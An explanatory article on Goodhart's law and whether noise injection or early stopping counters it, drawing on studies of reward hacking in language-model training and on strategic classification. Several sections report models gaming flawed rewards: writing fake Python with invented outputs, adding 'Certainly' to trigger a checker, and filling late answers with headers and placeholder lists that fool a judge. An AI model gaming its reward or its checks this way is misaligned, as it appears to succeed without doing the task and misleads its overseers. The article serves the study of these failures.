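# Noise injection and early stopping as remedies for Goodhart effects

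## What goes wrong when a proxy is optimised hard, and why propose noise or stopping?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people adopt it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and writers on education, public administration and machine learning now apply it to their own fields. Two of the proposed remedies come from machine-learning training. One is to add randomness so that the measure becomes harder to exploit. The other is to stop optimising before the measure diverges from the goal.

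The true goal is what a system's designer wants, which is often difficult or impossible to measure. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the designer rewards or optimises instead. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a typical example. The company wanted its language models to give helpful and factually accurate answers, but a person has to check an answer carefully to judge either quality. It therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences, and used that model's scores as the proxy in training.

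Over-optimisation means pursuing a proxy past the point where performance on the true goal starts to fall. Gaming means raising one's score on the proxy in ways that do not serve the true goal, as when a pupil memorises the answers to a leaked exam. Over-optimisation can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search has gone on for too long. Noise injection means deliberately adding randomness to inputs, targets, checks or decisions. Early stopping means ending optimisation while the proxy can still rise, usually based on a held-out measure of quality that somebody monitors but does not optimise.

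### The wordings of the law

*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) traces Goodhart's law to the British debate over monetarism. In 1970, Goodhart and Crockett asked whether the quantity of money was a leading indicator of output and prices, and their initial results suggested a fairly stable relationship. Goodhart was far less hopeful in a later paper on British monetary management, where he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policy-makers put pressure on it "for control purposes".

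Mari (2018) sets this beside the version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities. She drew on Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". Goodhart later referred to Strathern's wording in an encyclopedia entry, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out.

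Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, and Strathern's is about the worth of a measure. Neither is a claim that the thing people cared about gets worse. Likewise, a Goodhart effect is a weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and the true goal when somebody optimises the proxy, which does not require the goal itself to suffer. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a collapse of that statistical relationship and distinguishes four ways it happens.

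### Four variants

The regressional variant arises because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. Height helps in basketball, but *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best player's height as 6 feet 3 inches, and a seven-footer picked at random would probably not play as well. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. If the goal and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same spread, a candidate who scores 4 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 2, and one who scores 6 has an expected value of 3. The higher score overstates the goal value by more on average, but the candidate with that score is still the better choice on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

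In the extremal variant, selection reaches values of the proxy so extreme that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball.

The causal variant occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot's answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

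The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may be legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to kill for the bounty, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

### The rise and the fall

A proxy can help for a while and then do harm. For example, let the proxy be x and the true goal be x − x²/20.

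| Proxy x | True goal | Gap between them | Change in the goal per extra unit of x, at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | −1 |
| 30 | −15 | 45 | −2 |

The goal peaks at 5 when x = 10. By x = 20 the gain is gone, and at x = 30 the result is much worse than if nobody had pursued the proxy. The proxy rises throughout. An analyst who had seen only values of x between 0 and 5 would have found that the goal always rose with the proxy. A straight line through the goal's values at the two ends of that range predicts 22.5 at x = 30, where the true value is −15.

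The gap column shows the gap widening from the start, throughout the period when the goal is still improving, so a widening gap alone doesn't show that the optimiser has gone too far. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar course in language model training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with genuine quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

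### Sohl-Dickstein's analogy with overfitting

In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein called the falling half of the curve the strong version of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target and is optimised effectively, the thing it stands for gets worse. He likened this to overfitting, in which a model learns the particulars of its training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. A researcher who wants an image classifier to do well on a test set may not train on that set, since that would be cheating, so they train on separate images as a proxy for the test set and minimise an error score as a proxy for accuracy. At first, performance improves on both sets. Later, performance on the training set keeps improving while performance on the test set stalls and then often gets worse.

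Sohl-Dickstein concedes in a footnote that the two ideas are not identical. Strictly, overfitting means that results on the proxy become better than results on the goal, which can happen without the goal getting worse in absolute terms. In the main text, he claims more boldly that it mostly does not matter what the goal and the proxy are.

That goes too far as a general law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme discrepancies between goal and measure are. If very large errors are rare enough, as under a bell curve, a top score still reflects some real merit. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are far more common than under a bell curve, most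 of the highest scorers have a huge error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the benign case, where the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful. These results assume that goal and error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not change the result when both tails are light, but they also built an example with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation occurs. The strong form is therefore one possible outcome, and how likely it is depends on the proxy.

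The essay's practical proposal is to borrow the remedies for overfitting. Sohl-Dickstein lists six:

- choose proxies closer to the goal
- penalise extreme or complex behaviour
- inject noise
- stop early
- restrict the capacity of the system
- increase its capacity

In machine learning, injecting noise means adding random jitter to a model's inputs, parameters or internal state. For society, he suggests, among other things, giving quizzes at random times so that students learn the material and cram less, and having securities exchanges vary when they process trades by about a second. He also proposes a lottery weighted by rank for places at competitive schools.

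He thinks early stopping is the most effective single tool against catastrophic overfitting. In training, the decision to stop usually relies on validation loss, which is measured on held-out data. One of his social versions is to leave only a short time between a call for proposals and the deadline, so that applicants submit what they have ready instead of putting resources into the application. Another is to suspend trading when stock volatility passes a threshold.

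He presents these ideas tentatively. He calls his examples of the strong law in society "possibly facile". After his most daring noise proposal, randomising details of the electoral system on voting day, he adds that he does not claim all of these are good ideas: "Just ... ideas." He also urges scientists to build formal connections between overfitting and problems in economics or political science, which implies that the analogy still lacks them.

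### Three causes of the gap

How well the analogy with overfitting holds depends on why the proxy and the goal differ. They can differ because of chance error in a finite sample, a target that is wrong however much data there is, or people reacting to the measure. Overfitting comes mainly from chance error.

In his own demonstration, Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. A model with 4 adjustable parameters followed the points smoothly but could not hit them all. A model with 10 could hit them all, but only by swinging wildly elsewhere, so its predictions for new inputs would be very poor. A model with 10,000 hit every point and ran smoothly between them. The target here is sound, because the points are valid evidence about the curve, but there are too few of them. With many more points from the same source, the 10-parameter model would swing much less.

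A wrong target does not improve in this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward r as a weighted sum of true acceptability q and a spurious component s, so that r = αq + (1 − α)s. With α = 0.8, an answer A with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9, perhaps because it sounds confident, gets a reward of 0.58. An answer B with q = 0.6 and s = 0.2 gets only 0.52, even though it is more acceptable. In the paper's formula, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means harder optimisation. If the two answers start out equally likely, A becomes about 1.8 times as likely as B at λ = 0.1 and about 400 times as likely at λ = 0.01. If raters share a taste for confident answers, collecting more ratings measures that taste more precisely but does not remove it from the reward.

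The distinction also explains why the essay's list recommends both less capacity and more. Sohl-Dickstein reports that making models bigger works surprisingly well in machine learning, yet he calls it a terrible idea to make institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals. A very large model can fit chance errors without distorting its other predictions, but more capability does not correct a wrong target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the second point. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. With a suitable proxy and tight enough limits on its capabilities, the agent can still do better than the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law, and it gives a reason to limit optimisation that does not depend on overfitting.

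When people react to a measure, its relationship to the outcome changes. Suppose a lender finds that people who pay their phone bills early also repay their loans, and starts to lend on that basis. Once applicants learn of the rule, unreliable borrowers pay their phone bills early too, and early payment no longer predicts repayment. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of new cases differing from old ones. In the lending example, the link between behaviour and outcome changes because someone bases decisions on it, so data from before the rule don't reflect the change. An AI system might in principle game its reward model in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded that possibility from its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its findings might break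 down with stronger ones.

The evidence that noise and early stopping work in machine learning comes largely from their use against overfitting, in which a model fits chance errors in its training data. A school that teaches to the test, or a company whose reward model favours confident prose, has a different problem, so success against overfitting does not show that the same tools will work there.

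### Three jobs for noise

Sohl-Dickstein's noise proposals also work by different mechanisms. Random jitter inside a neural network, where there is no strategic opponent, prevents reliance on one feature. If any detail of an image may be blurred or missing on a given pass, the network cannot base its answer on a single patch of pixels and has to rely on several.

Randomness in a decision can reduce the gain from one more point. Under a sharp cut-off, a single mark may decide whether a candidate gets a place, so a candidate just below the line has a strong incentive to gain that mark by any means. If the chance of a place rises gradually with the score, the same mark changes the odds only slightly. The jitter at the securities exchange has a similar effect on speed, since a lead of a thousandth of a second is worth little when processing times vary by a full second. This can work even if everyone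 knows the rule in advance, because it relies on reducing the reward for extra effort on the proxy, not on secrecy.

With the surprise quiz, by contrast, the teacher hides information. The teacher picks the date at random so that students who plan to cram the night before don't know when to do it. This works only while students cannot predict or discover the date.

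## Does noise keep a learning system from exploiting a flawed target?

Jitter counteracts overfitting because it raises the training error of solutions that are sensitive to small changes in the input. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying an input x by a weight w, and the trainer adds noise with mean zero and variance σ² to x each time. The average squared error is then (wx − y)² + σ²w². The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is a penalty on steepness that the noise creates without anyone writing it into the objective. Christopher Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) that small input noise has roughly this effect in neural networks too. Jitter would have penalised the wildly swinging curve in Sohl-Dickstein's demonstration.

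Dropout, which Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described in 2014, adds noise inside the network by switching off a random share of its units at each training step. A unit then cannot depend on particular other units being active, so it has to learn something useful alongside many different sets of units.

Both methods guard against chance errors in the examples. A wrong target needs a separate argument.

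### Why zero-mean noise leaves the best policy unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned more. Researchers call the model's way of choosing outputs its policy. Let R(y) be the proxy reward for output y, and add noise ε that has mean zero and does not depend on y. Then

E[R(y) + ε] = E[R(y)] + E[ε] = E[R(y)].

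Adding zero-mean noise to the reward doesn't change any policy's expected reward, so the policy that maximised the flawed reward still maximises it. If a stock template earns 0.8 on average and an honest answer earns 0.7, the template still leads by 0.1 on average however large the noise is, although the learner needs more samples to detect the difference.

Pass-or-fail rewards behave in nearly the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by the automatic checkers that score a language model's answers in training. Suppose a checker passes wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and fails right ones with probability ρ⁻, and its errors depend only on whether the answer is right. The difference in expected reward between a right and a wrong answer then shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The same arithmetic applies if a designer deliberately flips a flawed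 checker's verdicts at random. Say the template always passes and an honest answer passes 70% of the time. If each verdict has a 20% chance of being flipped, J is 0.6, and the expected reward is 0.8 for the template and 0.62 for the honest answer. The template's lead falls from 0.3 to 0.18, but it still ranks first. Only a flip rate above 50% would reverse that order, and it would also reverse every other preference the reward teaches.

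The smaller lead does matter if training also penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Random flips shrink the differences in reward but not the penalty, so the best policy stays closer to the starting model. In the earlier example, training at λ = 0.1 made the confident answer A about 1.8 times as likely as the more acceptable answer B. If random errors halve the difference in reward, A becomes about 1.35 times as likely as B. Doubling λ has exactly the same effect. Noise here indirectly weakens optimisation, which limits real improvement as well as the exploit.

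Noise of this kind also cannot separate two behaviours that the proxy scores alike. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how an evaluator compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. Adding noise with the same average to both scores leaves them tied on average.

That leaves two ways for zero-mean noise to help. It can change what the model learns before it reaches the optimum, which matters because training usually ends before then. Or it can be larger for exploits than for real improvements, so that the model learns the real improvements first.

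### How Rubric Dropout works

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to use both. They worked with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can collect the same points on each of them, whatever the answer contains.

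Their method removes a random fraction f of the criteria from the reward at each training step and always keeps at least three. Write w_k for the weight of criterion k, s_k for the judge's verdict (1 if met, 0 if not) and m_k for the mask (1 if kept, 0 if dropped). The reward becomes

R̃ = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k.

The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so the method adds no judging cost. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

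The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. If every response had its own mask, a response could get a higher advantage just because it was graded on easier criteria. Yang and colleagues therefore draw one mask for the whole group and a new one at the next step.

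Their analysis looks at the advantage before the division. Let δ_k be a response's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict on it. Under the full rubric the response's lead is u = Σ w_k δ_k. If each criterion survives independently with probability 1 − f, the masked lead has

mean (1 − f)u and variance f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k².

The objection still applies to the mean, because dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor and dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes this. But the variance differs between responses. Suppose one response beats its group by 0.8 on a single criterion of weight 5, and another beats it by 0.8 on each of five criteria of weight 1. Both have a lead of 4, and at f = 0.5 both leads average 2 under the mask. The standard deviation is 2 for the first response and about 0.9 for the second. A noisier signal takes longer to learn from, so the model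 should learn the broad improvement sooner.

Randomly masking criteria helps only to the extent that exploits depend on single criteria. If a doctor puts a heavy weight on naming the right dose, a response that gets the dose right faces the same noise as a trick worth the same number of points. A template that satisfies five generic criteria counts as a broad improvement. Masking also doesn't correct a judge's mistakes, so a response that fools the judge on every criterion earns full marks whichever criteria remain. Yang and colleagues present the variance calculation as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

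Independent dropout is also weaker when criteria overlap. If r criteria restate one requirement, it removes all of them with probability f^r. With three copies and f = 0.5, this happens on one step in eight, and on the other steps at least one copy still rewards the same behaviour. One medical rubric in the training data has three criteria about how rare a child's elbow injury becomes after the age of five. Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria before training and drops each group as a unit, which removes the requirement with probability f. In a check on saved science responses, dropping half the criteria independently removed only 20% of the variance in the reward, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. The estimate for dropping blocks was about 30%.

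### What dropout did to the gold score

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 16 responses per prompt. They trained one set on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. They trained the other set on science rubrics and tested it on 368 ResearchQA questions not used in training. The training judge was gpt-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, that judge and claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the same test responses. The stronger judge supplied the gold score, the experiment's stand-in for the true goal, though it is also a language model and can make mistakes.

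Without dropout, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose on the medical test until about step 240. The gold judge's score then fell while the training judge's climbed to 72%.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 |
| Medical, 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
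| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 |
| Science, 30% dropout | 69.4 | 56.8 | 12.6 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 | 12.4 |

The peaks are close together and most of the difference appears afterwards, so dropout mainly slowed the decline without preventing it. On the science test, the run with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4 points below its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points for the ordinary run. When Yang and colleagues continued the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the training data, dropout kept its lead.

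Some of their evidence suggests that dropout does more than delay the same deterioration. They tracked overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. When 40% of criteria were overclaimed on the medical test, the model with 50% dropout had a gold score of 31.3, compared with 28.5 for the ordinary model. If dropout had only slowed the ordinary run, the two scores should have been about equal. The gains were also largest on demanding criteria. At step 600 on the science test, the gold judge accepted 41.9% of comparison criteria for the model without dropout and 55.9% for the model with 50% dropout. Late responses from the ordinary model consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

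Yet stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have beaten using dropout without early stopping. It would have scored 31.2 on the medical test against 30.1, and 67.5 on the science test against 57.4. The same holds for both smaller models on both tests. A best score is partly luck, since it is the highest of about thirty noisy evaluations. Luck might explain the 1.1-point difference on the medical test, but it probably doesn't explain the 10-point difference on the science test. Combining dropout with stopping at the peak would have raised the scores only to 31.5 and 69.8.

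Finding the peak to stop at requires regular checks by the gold judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. The cost is still manageable because the gold judge grades only a test set. The size of the science dataset implies that the training judge grades roughly 1,000 responses per step, or 20,000 between checks. Each check covered 703 questions, including some that the final analysis left out, and costs as much as about 14,000 training gradings if the texts are equally long. A team that can afford these checks gets more from stopping than from dropout. Dropout is more useful to a team that has no trustworthy judge or may stop too late.

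### How far to trust the dropout result

On the medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model's late gold score was higher with 20% to 50% dropout than with none, but lower with 60%. The score was 28.2 without dropout, 28.7 at 20%, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%. The variance formula does not explain the drop at 60%, since f(1 − f) is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the few remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

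Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a method called POW3R that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. Its late gold score of 27.0 was the lowest of any 8-billion-parameter run on the medical test, and it overclaimed the most. One plausible reason is that responses differ most on the criteria the model is just learning to game, so the method concentrates reward there. They used a simplified version without the original's smoothing over time, so the result may not hold for POW3R as published.

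Nearly all of these figures come from one run per condition. The main exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on the medical test, for which Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice and got late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The ordinary run scored 23.2, so the paper's largest medical gain, 3.0 points, comes from the first dropout run and disappears in the second. Block Dropout, also run twice, scored 25.1 and then 25.9. The paper compares the second run of each method, which puts Block Dropout 2.8 points ahead of 50% dropout. In the first runs, it was 1.1 points behind.

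Two runs with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any effect of dropout on the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at that size are less likely to be due to chance. Dropout runs beat the ordinary run in eleven of the twelve comparisons in the main results and tied in the other. The evidence that dropout slows the decline is moderately good, but the best fraction and the size of the benefit remain uncertain.

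### When an exploit pays only some of the time

Randomness can do more if it lowers the average reward of the exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one version, the checker passed any response that contained the word "python". The models could not run code, but they learned to write text that looked like Python and make up a number as its output, and their accuracy collapsed.

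When the checker rewarded wrong "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The smaller of the two models at first moved toward collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the flaw, and training ran almost as well as with a perfect checker.

This noise does not have zero mean, because it lowers the exploit's average reward. An exploit rewarded half the time has an expected reward of 0.5, so it becomes the worse choice once a model solves more than half the problems honestly. A fixed reward of 0.5 for every wrong "python" response would have the same average, and Egashira and colleagues did not test whether the randomness itself added anything. To reward the exploit less often, a designer would have to recognise it, and a designer who can recognise it could stop rewarding it altogether.

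An occasional accurate check does not require such knowledge. In the same study, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a correct one on some training steps. For flaws that had only limited the model's performance, using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to recover most of the loss. Preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models generally kept producing what the flawed checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The correct checks improved the target, which noise alone cannot do.

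### Tolerating random errors is a different matter

Many recent experiments add random errors to rewards, but most start from a sound checker and measure how much damage the errors do. Egashira and colleagues tested random and systematic errors separately, which makes the contrast between them clear. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved on a single attempt after training.

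| Checker used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

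A model cannot learn to trigger an error that occurs at random, but it can learn to write "Certainly" if that word triggers the error. "Certainly" did less harm than "python" because the models could add it to an otherwise sound solution. The models that learned to write "Certainly" stopped improving once nearly everything they wrote passed, while those that learned to write "python" did so instead of reasoning correctly.

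Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern across the studies they reviewed. In one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark even when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped, so tolerance varies widely between models. The noise is not expected to improve on the clean run in any of this work, so the results can show at most that random errors do little harm, not whether they would repair a bad target.

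*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that robustness studies treat errors as random corruption, while the programming tests developers use get the same tasks wrong every time. Yet some persistent flaws go unexploited even without added noise. In that paper, Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and that the false passes did not grow over 800 steps.

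Engineers who train with an error-prone checker usually try to cancel its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses estimated error rates to correct the training signal, and Gupta and Joshi report that this raised one score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers because of their format. Such a correction also shows the limits of adding noise on purpose, because a designer who flips verdicts at a known rate could apply it and recover the original flawed reward on average. The flips therefore add no information about what is wrong with that reward.

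Random errors might still help by delaying exploitation. If they slow all learning, they should also slow the discovery of an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A delay could prevent exploitation if training ends before the model discovers the exploit, but the errors would also slow the intended learning. The reviewed studies did not test that trade-off directly.

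### Training on pure noise

The extreme case of noise is a reward that carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized for mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards give every answer the same expected reward, so the gain must come from the learning process.

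Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can push the probability of each token, or piece of a word. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach, so the limit never blocks an increase. A token with a probability of 0.01 hits its ceiling at 0.012. Because of this difference, random updates can strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit in this model was reasoning in computer code without running it. The share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%, and these responses were more likely to be correct. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

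Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to test questions that had leaked into the model's original training data, so that random rewards prompted it to retrieve memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi cite that paper's finding that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On freshly generated calculations, which could not have leaked, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such training activates stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi report that this study also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which memorised Qwen data cannot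 explain, and they regard the question as open.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the model's input. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. Putting an instruction to solve a maths problem before the strings produced a sharply different result from using the strings alone, although the rewards were equally uninformative.

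These experiments have no flawed target for a model to exploit, so they cannot show that noise protects against one. They do show that noise that averages to zero can still change what a model learns, and that the direction of the change depends on what the model already tends to do. On Shao and colleagues' account, random rewards would strengthen a common bad behavior as readily as a good one. In their experiment, random rewards also made the model's outputs more uniform. Rubric Dropout instead made outputs more varied. Late in training on the science rubrics, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, averaged 0.347 with dropout and 0.295 without it.

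## How does randomness change what a person gains by gaming a score?

A student who knows the admissions rule can weigh the effort or money a few extra marks would take against what those marks would bring. Researchers study such situations as strategic classification. A decider publishes a rule that turns a score into a yes or a no, knowing that people will then choose whether altering their scores is worthwhile. In the standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, everyone wants a yes, the difficulty of altering a score is known and the same for everyone, and altering it doesn't improve the person's real ability. The rule always gives the same answer for a given score. A random rule instead gives each score a probability of a yes, which can make an extra mark worth less than the effort or money it takes.

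### From a cut-off to a slope

Suppose every applicant gains 10 from a university place and loses 1 for each point they fake. The university wants to admit exactly those whose true score is at least 70. If it admits everyone who reports 70 or more, an applicant with a true score of 64 can fake 6 points and still gain 4 overall. Everyone with a true score between 60 and 70 gains by faking, and they all get in.

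Now suppose the probability of admission rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a range of w points. Each extra point inside the range raises the chance of a place by 1/w, so it is worth 10/w. At w = 10, a faked point is worth exactly what it costs. When w is greater than 10, it is worth less than it costs, so faking no longer brings a net gain.

A range that is too narrow achieves nothing. At w = 5, the range runs from 67.5 to 72.5, and an applicant gives up 1 and gains 2 for each point faked inside it, so anyone who starts faking does best to continue to the top of the range. Applicants below the range will do the same if their true score is above 62.5. The outcome is the same as with a sharp cut-off at 72.5.

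The slope causes wrong decisions inside the range. If the range runs from 65 to 75 and applicants who would only break even by gaming stay honest, an unqualified applicant at 68 has a 30% chance of a place, and a qualified one at 72 has a 30% chance of rejection. With ten applicants for every point of true score, the range contains 100 people, and the university makes the wrong decision for 25 of them on average.

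The university could avoid these mistakes by raising the cut-off to 80. Applicants with true scores between 70 and 80 would then gain by faking their way to 80, while those below 70 would not, so all the qualified applicants would get in and no one else would. But the 100 qualified applicants between 70 and 80 would spend an average of 5 each on faking marks, or 500 in total, which is the value of 50 places.

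| Rule | Wrong decisions | Qualified applicants' spending on faking, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Cut-off at 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Probability rising from 65 to 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Probability rising from 60 to 80 | 50 | 0 |

A university that counts only its own mistakes would choose the cut-off at 80, but the slope looks better to someone who also counts what applicants waste on gaming the score.

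### The most efficient rule leaves nobody a reason to fake

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) defines a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on altering their scores, measured as a fraction of the prize. In the example, the slope from 65 to 75 loses 25 by this measure and the best cut-off loses 50.

Their first theorem is that, among all fixed and random rules, one of the most efficient is a rule under which nobody gains by faking. It applies when there is a single score, lowering it costs nothing, and raising it in two steps costs at least as much as raising it in one.

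The example shows how the proof works. Under the cut-off at 80, an applicant with a true score of 76 gives up 4 to get a place worth 10, a net gain of 6. A rule that gives this applicant a 60% chance of a place for an honest 76 leaves them just as well off, with nothing to gain by faking. Doing the same for everyone turns the cut-off into a probability of admission that rises between scores of 70 and 80. The university now rejects 50 qualified applicants on average, and this loss exactly offsets the saving from the faking that has stopped, which was worth 50 places. If unqualified applicants had been faking their way in, the change would also have reduced their chances, so efficiency cannot fall. In this case it can still improve, because moving the range down by five points halves the mistakes.

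Braverman and Garg note that the theorem holds only if wasted spending gets at least as much weight as mistakes. If a decider cares only about accuracy, randomness helps in fewer cases, mainly those where no cut-off can be set high enough. Their example is judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the cut-off has to rise, until it exceeds what a study can hold.

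If exam marks stop at 100 and applicants are willing to fake up to 60 marks to get a place, keeping out everyone whose true mark is below 70 would take a cut-off of 130, which is above the maximum. With a cut-off of 100, everyone above 40 fakes and 300 unqualified applicants get in. If the chance of admission instead rises steadily from zero at a mark of 40 to certainty at 100, there are 150 mistakes and nobody has a reason to fake.

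The range must be at least as wide as the value of the prize divided by the cost of a faked point. When faking costs little, the range must therefore be wide, and many mistakes occur within it. Braverman and Garg prove that the best achievable efficiency never rises when the cost of faking falls. If faking costs nothing, only a flat slope prevents it, which is equivalent to a lottery that ignores the score.

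### Keeping the promise

Once the slope has stopped the faking, the university can see everyone's true score. It could then avoid all mistakes by quietly admitting everyone at 70 or above. Braverman and Garg's second theorem shows more generally that whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed rule, the decider has a reason to abandon the random rule after people have responded. Applicants who expect that will go back to faking, so the university has to bind itself, for instance by letting an outside body run the draw. Competition makes this harder because a university that randomises bears all its own mistakes but has little effect on faking across the whole market.

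Their answer is to put the chance into the score. Suppose applicants can raise the mark they would get on average, but the exam adds an error they cannot control, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, one more point of average mark raises the chance of clearing a fixed cut-off by at most

1 / (σ√(2π)).

With σ = 4 this is just under 0.1, so a faked point is worth just under 1 and costs 1. So nobody fakes, even though the university uses a plain cut-off at 70. The university makes about 32 mistakes, compared with 25 on the slope, but it has no reason to break its promise, because it never sees the true score and an applicant who scores above 70 is more likely than not to be qualified.

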